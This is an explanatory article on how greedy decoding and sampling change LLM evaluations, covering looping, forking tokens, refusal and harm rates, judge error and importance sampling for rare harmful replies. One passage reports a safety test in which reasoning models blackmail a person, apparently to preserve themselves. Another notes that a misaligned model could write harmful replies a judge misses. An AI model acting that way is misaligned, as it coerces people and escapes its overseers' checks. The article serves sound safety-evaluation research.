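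Training that imitates another model's reasoning seems to contribute to looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which learned from QwQ-32B's reasoning, looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so OpenThinker3-1.5B must have learned it imperfectly. The student also looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

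To see how imperfect learning leads to loops, the researchers trained small models to find their way through a simple maze. A start point leads to a junction with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walker takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. The maze produces a loop as follows:

1. Going back to the start is easy to learn, so the model gives it a probability of 0.3.
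2. The correct branch is hard to identify, so the model divides the remaining 0.7 evenly among the five branches, which gives each of them 0.14.
3. Greedy decoding compares 0.3 with 0.14 and goes back to the start.
4. The walker returns to the junction and the same thing happens again.

Sampling from these probabilities would take one of the branches 70% of the time. Greedy decoding never takes one, because that 70% is split among five branches, just as compliance was split among many wordings in the borderline-request example. In one version of the experiment, where the training examples also included exploration of wrong branches, the trained model almost never reached the goal with greedy decoding but reached it 72% of the time at temperature 1.

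Even tiny errors in a model's probabilities can make greedy decoding loop. In another version, the training examples showed random choices among the branches, with a return to try again after each wrong choice. The trained model gave each branch roughly the correct probability of 0.2, but it gave some branches slightly more than others, and favored the same ones on later visits. Greedy decoding therefore kept returning to the same wrong branches and succeeded 44% of the time, while sampling succeeded about 99% of the time at every positive temperature tested.

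A higher temperature doesn't fix what the model failed to learn. In the version with exploration, walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. The samples show that the model is inefficient, while the greedy output makes this weakness look like complete failure. Real reasoning is far more complicated than a maze, and the researchers don't claim to have found every cause of looping. They also found little looping in several instruction-tuned models that don't reason at length. Whether further training makes greedy decoding more representative seems to depend on the kind of training.

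### How one token can change a long answer

Even when the greedy text doesn't loop, a sample is unlikely to match it exactly if it is long. If the greedy token has a probability of 0.99 at every step, the chance that a sample follows the greedy text for 500 tokens is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If the probability is 0.999, the chance is 61% for 500 tokens but again about 0.7% for 5,000 tokens, a length that reasoning models can easily reach.

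Most departures from the greedy text are harmless. A sample might write "so" where the greedy text has "therefore", or do two independent calculations in the opposite order, and still reach the same result, so the important question is how often a departure changes the outcome. If the most probable token has probability 0.99 at each step, a 500-token sample departs from it about five times. If each departure has a 2% chance of changing the final answer, about 90% of samples still reach the greedy answer, although fewer than 1% match the greedy text exactly.

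Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, studied this in GPT-3.5. At each position in a greedy answer, they also tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each. This showed how the probabilities of the final answers changed as the text grew. They call a token a forking token if replacing it with a likely alternative leads to very different outcomes.

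In one question about an actress, the model's most probable final answer at the start was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At the 34th token, the greedy text named Mia Sara instead, and nearly every continuation from there ended with that wrong answer. An estimate of the model's confidence in its final answer would be about 100% at the last token of this text but only about 40% at the first. Greedy decoding gave an answer that most samples from the original prompt would not have given.

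In a physics question, the right and wrong answers diverged when the model wrote down a number. The token "9" had a probability of 54% and led to a wrong answer, while "8", which began the right answer, had 29%. Other points of divergence were less obvious. In one arithmetic problem, the final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

Bigelow and colleagues used 30 questions from each of seven tasks and found that the risk of an abrupt change in the likely outcome varied greatly by task. They found at least one such change for 63% of the questions in a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% in a general knowledge test, 27% in school mathematics and none in a coin-flip puzzle.

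The earlier study sampled only 30 continuations per alternative, so some apparent changes could be chance. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) checked this on 100 multiple-choice questions, using an ordinary instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model, each with 8 billion parameters. It used 200 continuations, and 1,000 for two of the questions. Most of the fluctuation between positions was sampling noise. Answer probabilities stayed flat or drifted slowly for long stretches, with sudden changes at a few forking points. These results make long reasoning look less chaotic than the earlier study suggested, and fit the idea that most departures are harmless. But the continuations were at most 1,536 tokens long, so longer reasoning might have more forks.

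Outcomes can also change gradually. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They chose chains of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, copied beginnings of different lengths from those chains into prompts without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations of each. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Searching only for forking tokens would miss this kind of influence.

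Macar and colleagues also studied a safety test in which models sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to preserve themselves. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of reasoning that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 new continuations from each sentence. Sentences about self-preservation had very little effect on whether the model blackmailed, and resampling easily removed them. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect. Someone who read only one chain, whether greedy or sampled, could easily conclude that the desire to survive had caused the blackmail.

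Yang and colleagues report that accuracy dropped sharply when they resampled a reasoning model's answers from the 25th or the 200th token, which seems to conflict with all this. They take the drop as evidence that the model had committed to a path. But if the same model finishes a truncated random sample with the same settings, the result is another random sample, so average accuracy can't change. The drop must therefore reflect something else, such as which answers were resampled or a difference in settings, and it doesn't show that resampling itself lowers accuracy.

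### Voting over sampled answers

If different chains of reasoning often reach the same answer, one can sample several chains and keep the most frequent answer, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. This estimates the model's most common behaviour, counting two outputs as the same behaviour if their final answers match, whatever the reasoning.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer otherwise. A vote over 15 samples is right about 79% of the time, and a vote over 101 samples about 98% of the time. Greedy decoding would give the same answer every time, and it could be either one, depending on which continuation it picks where the two answers diverge. Voting can work even when most samples are wrong, provided they give different wrong answers. In the karate problem, four of the wrong samples gave 10, 1, 16 and 9, so the correct answer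 might have won with only 11% of the votes.

Yang and colleagues tested how quickly accuracy stabilizes as more answers are put to a vote. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 16.4 points with single answers to 5.1 with votes over 16 answers. It fell from 14.3 to 3.2 for a reasoning model of the same size, and from 27.8 to 9.2 for the base model. Single answers varied less in the two models with further training, as one would expect if that training had concentrated their answers, but voting still reduced their standard deviations by more than two thirds.

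A majority vote is still the wrong measurement if the evaluator wants to know how often a behaviour occurs. Macar and colleagues asked the reasoning model Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job candidate, and selected eight prompts to which its answers varied. Across these prompts, it said yes an average of 46.3% of the time. For a prompt with exactly that rate, a majority vote over 1,001 runs would reject the candidate about 99% of the time. But if an employer ran the model once for each of many equally qualified candidates, nearly half would get an interview.

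## Do greedy and sampled safety tests reach the same verdict?

A greedy safety test scores a model by the share of prompts whose greedy reply is harmful. A sampled test measures the rate of harmful replies to each prompt, then averages those rates. The two scores are comparable because each estimates the fraction of replies to these prompts that will be harmful.

Researchers often compare the greedy score with the share of prompts for which at least one of several samples was harmful. This share can only go up as they draw more samples. A model that answered every prompt harmfully 3% of the time would score about 3% with one sample per prompt, 22% with eight and 95% with a hundred. This measure makes sense when a single harmful reply would be a disaster, and Angell and colleagues use it with 10,000 samples per query. But comparing it with one greedy reply changes both the decoding method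 and the number of tries.

### Toxic replies and forgotten facts

Scholten and colleagues argued against greedy tests in a 2025 ICLR paper. They sampled 1,024 replies to each of 100 harmful requests from three small, older models (Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B), and a classifier estimated the probability that each reply was harmful. They plotted these scores for one request per model, and in all three plots the sampled replies scored higher on average than the greedy reply.

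Scholten and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent. For the full set of requests, though, they plot upper bounds on the harm rates, not averages. These bounds are higher than the observed rates by design. A high bound still means that many samples were harmful, but the direct evidence about averages comes from very few requests.

Scholten and colleagues also studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Other researchers had trained a Llama 2 model to forget Harry Potter, and its greedy answers to questions about the books suggested that the training had worked. Scholten's team sampled 1,024 answers to each question and counted a leak whenever an answer contained the right keyword. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. At the 99% confidence level they used, a bound of 10% means that about 80 of the 1,024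 answers, or 8%, contained the keyword. Luck may explain a few of those keywords, but it seems unlikely to explain so many.

Scholten and colleagues' other unlearning experiment partly supports greedy testing. They tried to make Phi-1.5 forget some of 200 invented author profiles, and scored its answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answers. For two of the forgetting methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference, the greedy scores of 0.32 and 0.33 matched the average scores of the sampled answers.

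They object that the samples varied a lot around that average. An average of 0.32 could mean that every answer overlaps with the truth by about a third, or that a third of the answers reveal the whole secret and the rest reveal nothing. The second case is much worse if the secret is a password. On one question, they found pairs of forgetting methods with identical greedy scores but very different spreads.

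Their remedy would also make greedy tests more accurate, because it makes the model's sampled answers to the questions it should forget nearly all the same. They added a term to the training objective that lowers the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities on those questions, and a small opposing term that keeps its other answers varied. As they gave the first term more weight, the variety of answers to the forgotten questions fell towards zero.

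### What a run of clean samples proves

An evaluator who sees no leak in 1,024 samples can't conclude that the leak rate is zero, but can put a limit on it. Scholten and colleagues use a standard method, the Clopper-Pearson bound. For a run of samples without any leaks, it works like this:

1. Suppose the true leak rate is p. The chance that n independent samples are all clean is (1 − p)^n.
2. If p were 1%, the chance of 1,024 clean samples would be about 1 in 30,000, so a rate that high is hard to believe.
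3. Find the rate at which the chance is exactly 5%, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, the answer is about 3/n.
4. Any higher rate would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, so this rate is the upper bound with 95% confidence.

| Clean samples, with no leaks | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Upper bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
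| 1,024 | 0.29% | 0.45% |

The method also works when some samples leak. Ten leaks in 1,024 samples give an observed rate of just under 1% and a 95% upper bound of just under 1.7%.

For graded scores, such as the overlap with a true answer, Scholten and colleagues use a different bound that holds for every threshold at once. It adds a fixed margin of √(ln(1/α)/2n) to the observed share of answers above the threshold, where n is the number of samples and α is 5% for 95% confidence. With 1,024 samples the margin is 3.8 percentage points, so the graded bound is much looser than the yes-or-no bound when leaks are rare.

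A single clean sample shows only that the leak rate is probably below 95%, which is useless. A greedy output doesn't support even that conclusion, because the calculation assumes random draws. Further greedy runs would normally repeat the same reply.

The bound applies to one prompt, one set of decoding settings and one judge. Scholten and colleagues sampled with top-p at 0.9, so their bounds don't cover replies that begin with a token this setting removes. If the judge misses half of all leaks, the correct bound is twice as high. An evaluator who computes a 99% bound for each of 100 prompts should expect up to one of the bounds to be wrong.

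### Greedy runs that agree with each other

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 replies did not all get the same label.

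These percentages probably make the models look more erratic than they are, since a request counts as changing label if even one of its 20 labels differs. If a judge mislabelled 1% of replies at random, about 18% of requests would change label even if the model always gave the same reply. Larsen found some noise of this kind among requests whose five greedy replies were identical. The judge gave those replies mixed labels for 5.8% of such requests with Qwen 2.5 and 0.2% with Llama 3.1. Many changes were also between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests that changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

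Compliance rates, unlike label changes, show whether greedy decoding makes a model look safer or more dangerous. Larsen's greedy test found more compliance than plain sampling did, contrary to the usual worry that greedy decoding makes a model look safer. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1, which was plain sampling because Larsen didn't use top-p or top-k. The rate there was 3.0%, whereas Larsen's other figures imply an average of about 6% across all four temperatures. Larsen suggests that the replies at temperature 1 may have been less coherent and so less able to help with anything. Some full compliance may also have turned into partial help.

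One of Larsen's comparisons shows that greedy results are repeatable, but it doesn't show that they match the samples, so it supports greedy testing less than it appears to. A single greedy reply from Llama 3.1 agreed with the "ground truth" 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% for a single reply at temperature 1. The ground truth at each temperature is the majority label of the five runs at that same temperature, so the 98.7% measures how often one greedy run agrees with the majority of five greedy runs that include it.

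With perfectly deterministic decoding and a consistent judge, the figure would be 100% for any model. It falls short partly because graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which can change the top token when two are nearly tied. All five greedy replies were identical for 73.4% of requests with Llama 3.1 and for only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5. Larsen recommends one run per prompt for greedy tests and more at higher temperatures. A single greedy run makes sense for testing a system that decodes greedily, but it doesn't show what a system that samples will do.

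### One greedy reply against eight samples

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the most sweeping claim against greedy testing, that it creates an "illusion of robustness". The paper uses several collections of harmful requests. Some requests are direct, others are part of a story, and some come with a statement that a safety team will audit the reply or that nobody will see it. The paper compares one greedy reply with eight samples, and counts the samples as a failure if any of them is harmful.

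The first two columns of figures below are from the paper. The last is a calculation of the harm rate per sample that would produce the eight-sample result if the rate were the same for every request.

| Model | Greedy reply harmful | At least one of 8 samples harmful | Harm rate per sample that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30% | 55% | 9.5% |
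| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6% | 32% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 4.0% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that a greedy test misses 89% of the last model's risk. But a harm rate of 4% per sample, barely above the greedy score of 3%, would be enough to produce the 28%. The average would be higher than 4% because real harm rates vary between requests, but these figures don't show by how much. For Phi-2, the average harm rate could even be far below the greedy score.

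Their measure of the risk from sampling also can't be lower than the greedy score, whatever the model does, because it includes every request with a harmful greedy reply. The measure then adds requests with a safe greedy reply and at least one harmful sample.

It is also unclear how much of this was measured. In the caption to these results, Joshi and colleagues say the pattern appears "in our simulations". Their twelve "risk landscapes", one for each model, plot the formula 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is the chance of at least one harmful reply in k samples when each has a chance q of being harmful. They label the k = 1 curve as greedy decoding, but it gives the risk from one random sample. They also define the greedy reply as the most probable complete reply, which it isn't always.

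One of their examples compares greedy and sampled replies to the same request. The greedy reply was safe, but 3 of 16 samples were harmful, so the measured rate of harm is 0% with greedy decoding and about 19% with sampling. They chose this request as an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

Their basic argument is still correct but incomplete. If the greedy reply to a request is safe and 20% of samples are harmful, the greedy test understates the harm by 20 points. But if the greedy reply is harmful and only 20% of samples are, the test overstates the harm by 80 points. The overall score depends on how many requests of each kind the test contains.

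### Refusals in seven newer models

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, which aimed to stop models from refusing less at high temperatures. They tested seven models, including some from 2026, with up to 27 billion parameters. Each model received 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks, and about half of the prompts were harmful. For each prompt, they compared the greedy reply with ten samples at each of three temperatures. Three judge models voted on whether each reply was a refusal.

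At temperature 1, the samples mostly agreed with the greedy reply. When the greedy reply was a refusal, between 94.0% and 99.7% of the samples were refusals too, depending on the model and the benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of prompts that the model refused or answered as the benchmark intended differed by at most 0.2 percentage points between sampled and greedy replies on all three benchmarks. Sampling could have reduced refusals of harmful prompts without changing this overall score much if the model also answered more harmless ones, but its refusal figures suggest that any such reduction was small.

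In the same data, the measured disagreement between greedy decoding and sampling depends heavily on whether you count samples or prompts. On prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, only about 5.5% of samples at temperature 1 failed to refuse, but 17% of the prompts got at least one non-refusal in ten samples. Someone could report either number as the disagreement, though the second is about three times the first.

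Temperature 2 is well above the usual settings, and the gap was larger there. These are the results for the largest benchmark, with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused: greedy / sampled | Harmless prompts answered: greedy / sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% / 73.2% | 94.0% / 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% / 83.9% | 90.8% / 91.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.3% / 78.7% | 91.9% / 84.7% |
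| Gemma-4-E2B | 82.2% / 80.4% | 85.3% / 85.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 85.0% / 78.6% | 88.3% / 89.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.9% / 75.7% | 93.8% / 94.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% / 71.9% | 94.2% / 93.0% |

All seven models refused fewer harmful prompts when sampled. Across all three benchmarks, the sampled refusal rate was lower in 18 of 21 comparisons, higher in two and equal in one. Five of the seven models also answered slightly more of the harmless prompts, so for them sampling seems to have reduced refusals in general. Qwen3.8 did worse on both kinds of prompt, partly because up to 7% of its samples were gibberish, which Howard and colleagues count as a failure for either kind.

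A reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, so they also measured harm directly. When the greedy reply to a prompt was harmless, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the samples at temperature 2 were harmful. For these prompts, the greedy verdict was a good guide to the average sample, even at a very high temperature.

Howard and colleagues sampled most of the models at their recommended settings, which probably brought the samples closer to the greedy replies than plain sampling would have. For Qwen2.5, those settings were top-p at 0.8 and top-k at 20. With top-p at 0.8, an opening token that has at least 80% of the probability is always chosen. The results are therefore better evidence of what users of these models would see than of the full output distribution.

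Their proposed method makes a deployed system behave more like its greedy test. The system first generates a few tokens greedily. If they look like the start of a refusal, it finishes the refusal greedily and returns it. Otherwise, it discards them and samples a reply as usual. At temperature 2, this raised the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. An evaluator could reasonably test refusals greedily in such a system, because users would nearly always get the greedy refusal.

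### Which way should the bias run?

Greedy decoding usually rounds the refusal rate for a request to 0% or 100%. Suppose a model refuses each of 90 harmful requests 97% of the time and each of another ten 30% of the time, and that the greedy reply to each request shows the more common behaviour. The greedy refusal score is 90% and the sampled one is 90.3%. The scores nearly match because the greedy test overstates the refusal rate by 3 points on 90 requests and understates it by 30 points on the other ten, and these errors almost cancel.

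If all 100 requests were of the first kind, the greedy score would be 100% and the sampled score 97%. So greedy tests should make a model look slightly too safe on requests it nearly always refuses, and too dangerous on requests it usually helps with. This fits the small drops in refusals that Howard and colleagues found. It could also help explain why Larsen found more compliance with greedy decoding, if most of it came from requests the models usually complied with, but we can't tell from Larsen's averages.

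Stock phrases could produce a larger bias. What follows is an inference from how greedy decoding works, not an experimental result. Suppose that every refusal begins with the same token, which has probability r, and that compliance is split evenly among m other opening tokens:

1. Each compliant opening has probability (1 − r)/m.
2. Greedy decoding refuses if r is greater than (1 − r)/m.
3. This rearranges to r > 1/(m + 1).

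With one compliant opening, refusals need more than half of the probability for the greedy reply to be a refusal. With four equally likely compliant openings they need more than 20%, and with nine more than 10%, so the greedy reply could be a refusal even when the model complies almost 90% of the time. If compliance always began with "Sure" and refusals began in many different ways, the bias would be reversed, and greedy tests would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

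The argument assumes that the opening determines what the model goes on to do. This is true of nearly all refusals in Howard and colleagues' data. Of 8,512 greedy refusals, only 60 began as if the model were going to comply.

Refusals can also be very uniform. On the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, Qwen2.5 refused 91 times with greedy decoding, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". The bias would matter only if compliance also held most of the probability on prompts where greedy decoding produces this stock refusal, and the evidence suggests that it doesn't.

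Howard and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5's samples for the harmful prompts that it refused greedily:

| What the sample did | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with a familiar opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Refused in other words | 23.1% | 45.2% |
| Did not refuse | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Gibberish or unclear | 0.1% | 1.2% |

If stock refusals were often the most probable output while holding only a minority of the probability, far more than 4.3% of the samples at temperature 1 would be non-refusals. When the higher temperature moved samples away from the familiar openings, most were still refusals, worded differently. The top-p setting of 0.8 could have hidden some compliance on prompts where refusal openings held most of the probability, but not many cases where compliance was more common than refusal.

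This result comes from one model with 7 billion parameters, and most of the prompts were plainly harmful. A stock refusal is more likely to be the greedy output with less than half the probability when the model has no settled response to a request. Requests for copyrighted text would be a good place to look for this, since they were the least stable in Larsen's study. An evaluator could sample replies to each request, group them by opening token, and check whether the largest group does what most of the replies do.

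## How much rare misbehaviour can a greedy output hide?

Greedy and sampled tests often agree about a model's average reply, but an average is a poor guide to replies that turn up once in ten thousand tries, or once in a million. Suppose that one reply in a million to a popular request is dangerous and that the greedy reply is safe. An evaluator could repeat the greedy test for a year without seeing the dangerous reply, but users get sampled replies:

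| Sampled replies | Expected number of dangerous ones | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

If each reply has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous reply in a million is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. This is below 100%, although the expected number is one, because some batches of a million contain two or more dangerous replies and others contain none.

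### Ten thousand replies to each request

Angell and colleagues looked for such replies with 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without adding any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). Five instruction-tuned models answered each request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times with sampling at temperature 1. A small model trained as a judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

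The last column of this table, calculated from their results, gives the harm rate per sample that would produce the 10,000-sample figure if every request had the same rate.

| Model | Greedy reply harmful | At least one of 10,000 samples harmful | Harm rate per sample that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 0.053% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 0.013% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 0.010% |
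| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 0.003% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 0.002% |

In the greedy test, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to five of the 313 requests. With enough samples, it gave at least one harmful reply to nearly three quarters of them. Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful reply to one request in the greedy test and to more than fifty when sampled repeatedly.

These differences are large, but they come mostly from comparing one reply with the worst of 10,000. A harm rate of 0.013% on every request would produce Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%, and that rate is less than a hundredth of its greedy score of 1.6%. The real average must be higher than 0.013%, because rates vary between requests, but it could still be below 1.6%. Angell and colleagues also sampled 100 replies to each of 100 of the requests, and this model gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of those requests. Its average harm rate on them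 was therefore between about 0.1% and 11%, so we can't tell whether the greedy score underestimates or overestimates the average.

A fairer comparison sets one greedy reply against one random sample. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) did this in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* across all their experiments, most of which used jailbreaks. The judge counted 16.43% of the greedy replies and 14.07% of the single samples as harmful, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.063). When they sent plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the greedy reply was harmful for 16% of requests, one sample at temperature 1 for 12%, and at least one of 1,000 samples for 71%. The increase came entirely from drawing more samples, since switching from greedy decoding to sampling didn't raise the harm rate.

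The 10,000-sample figure is still the right one for assessing the risk from someone who wants a forbidden answer, since they can send the same request repeatedly and need only one success. A greedy test of Llama-3.1-8B would miss more than nine out of ten of the requests that eventually work. A company estimating the total number of harmful replies its users will get needs the average rate instead.

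The two measures can rank models differently. In the test with 100 samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 11% of requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 17%. Llama's share stayed lower until each model had produced about 1,000 samples per request, and was higher after that. Qwen's harmful replies are probably concentrated on fewer requests, where they are fairly common, while Llama's are rarer on each request but spread over more of them.

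In an invented example, model A gives harmful replies 10% of the time to one request in ten and never to the rest, while model B gives them 0.1% of the time to seven requests in ten and never to the rest. Greedy decoding would probably produce no harmful replies from either model. After 10,000 samples per request, B will have failed at least once on 70% of the requests and A on 10%. But A's average harm rate is 1% and B's is 0.07%, so A's users get about 14 times as many harmful replies.

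### When the judge is wrong

The results depend on an automatic judge, because three million replies per model are too many for people to read. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000. With 10,000 samples per request, the chance of at least one false flag is 63%, so the judge would mark 63% of requests as having a harmful reply, which is almost exactly the figure for Qwen2.5-7B.

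The judge can't have been wrong that often on every model, or Olmo-3-7B would also have scored at least 63%. If all of Olmo's flags were false, and equally likely on every request, the judge's error rate would be about 1 in 50,000, which would explain 17.9 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 points. But a judge may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on another's, so this argument is suggestive at best.

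Human checks of the same judge give more reason for caution. Beyer and colleagues had two people grade 400 replies that the judge had scored 0.5 or higher. They agreed that the reply was harmful in 59% of the greedy cases, and in 54% of the cases where the judge had flagged only one of the samples for a request. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 replies that the judge had flagged and found only 1,437 harmful (22%). (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Both studies used a lower cut-off than Angell and colleagues, and many of the replies they checked came from jailbreaks that distort a model's writing. The judge is probably more accurate on undistorted replies to plain requests, but neither study measured by how much.

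The problem gets worse as the behaviour gets rarer. The formula below comes from Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the judge catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags. If 0.1% of items are harmful and the false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of all flags are false. Missing harmful items distorts the estimate much less, since a judge that misses 10% of them makes the measured rate only about 10% too low.

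For common behaviours, a judge's errors can make the measured rate too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with a false-positive rate of 30% and a sensitivity of 90%. By the formula, this judge's measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

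true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Correcting the measured rate for the judge's errors works well for moderate rates and badly for tiny ones. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 replies is bad, and that the judge catches 90% of bad replies and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 safe ones. The judge then flags about 11 replies in 100,000, and about 10 of those flags are false. To correct the measured rate, the evaluator has to know the false-positive rate to within a fraction of 1 in 100,000. Just showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 safe replies with no false flags, and a person would have to confirm that each reply is safe.

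Reading the flagged replies takes much less work. With these numbers, 10,000 samples for each of 313 requests would produce about 340 flags, which one person could check in a few days. This would remove the false flags but would not find harmful replies that the judge missed. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful replies that a judge doesn't recognise.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request. If the judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000, the chance of at least two false flags in 10,000 samples is 26%, and the chance of at least five is 0.4%. Ignoring requests with fewer than five flags would therefore remove nearly all the errors, but it would also discard most requests whose true rate of unsafe replies is 1 in 10,000. These figures also depend on the judge's errors being independent, which they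 are not if the judge misreads a common phrase every time it appears.

### Importance sampling

To estimate a rate of 1 in a million to within about 10%, an evaluator would need 100 million samples of a single request. Importance sampling needs far fewer. It draws replies from a second model that shows the behaviour more often, then gives each reply a weight that corrects for the difference between the models:

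rate = average of [p(reply) / q(reply)] × harmful(reply), over replies from the second model

Here p is the reply's probability in the model under test, q is its probability in the second model, and harmful(reply) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. Suppose that there are only two possible harmful replies, with these probabilities:

| Reply | p (model under test) | q (second model) | Weight p/q | Expected number in 100 draws from the second model | Contribution |
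|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply A | 0.0009 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 30 | 0.09 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |
| All safe replies | 0.999 | 0.6 | not needed | 60 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.1. Dividing by the 100 draws gives 0.001, which is the true rate (0.0009 + 0.0001). A hundred draws from the model under test would contain no harmful reply about 90% of the time.

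The method can fail badly if the second model rarely writes the first model's most common bad reply. Suppose it writes B 40% of the time but A only once in 100,000 replies. A typical set of 100 draws then contains about 40 copies of B, each with a weight of 0.00025, and none of A. The resulting estimate is 0.0001, a tenth of the true value. Repeating the procedure would nearly always give a similar answer, but about once in a thousand repetitions A would turn up with a weight of 90, and the estimate would jump to about 0.9. The average over all repetitions is correct, but that doesn't help someone who runs the procedure only once.

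Angell and colleagues compared importance sampling with plain sampling, using the 10,000 samples per request as their reference. Importance sampling matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so about 500 were enough for rates around 1 in 10,000. They also tried it on harmless prompts, 20 that invite flattery and 20 that invite made-up facts. The savings were greater for flattery, which was the rarer behaviour.

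The reference is imprecise at these rates. If one of 10,000 samples is harmful, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. Some of their estimates are also far too low to check against the reference. For one request, they estimate Phi-4's harm rate at 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of plain sampling could confirm or refute.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested importance sampling on much rarer events. They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, mostly whether a particular token appears anywhere in the output. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the compute used to prepare the second model. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 Small,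 95% of the estimates for events below 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average across events. This margin is wide, but small enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk.

The appearance of a token is easy to define and requires no judge. The same accuracy may not be possible for a behaviour such as deception, which can take many forms that the second model might miss. The largest model tested also had only about 2.6 billion parameters.

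### Other ways to reach the tail

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from statistical physics. The method starts from one complete reply, picks a random point, and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that favours unusual replies, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Because the rule is known exactly, reweighting can recover how common each kind of reply is under ordinary sampling.

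They tested the method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, to estimate how often the model produces text that is very hard to read. For the same number of generated tokens, the method reached texts orders of magnitude rarer than any in 4.2 million plain samples. The estimates for the rarest texts were still changing when the runs ended, so they are probably right only to the nearest power of ten. The basic version needs only the model's replies, whereas Angell and colleagues' method needs the model's weights.

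Some of the unreadable stories were individually very probable. One was about a rhinoceros whose friend had a name ending in "ru", with the syllable repeated dozens of times. Like other low-entropy distractors, such a story might well turn up in a search for probable texts, although hardly any reader would see one.

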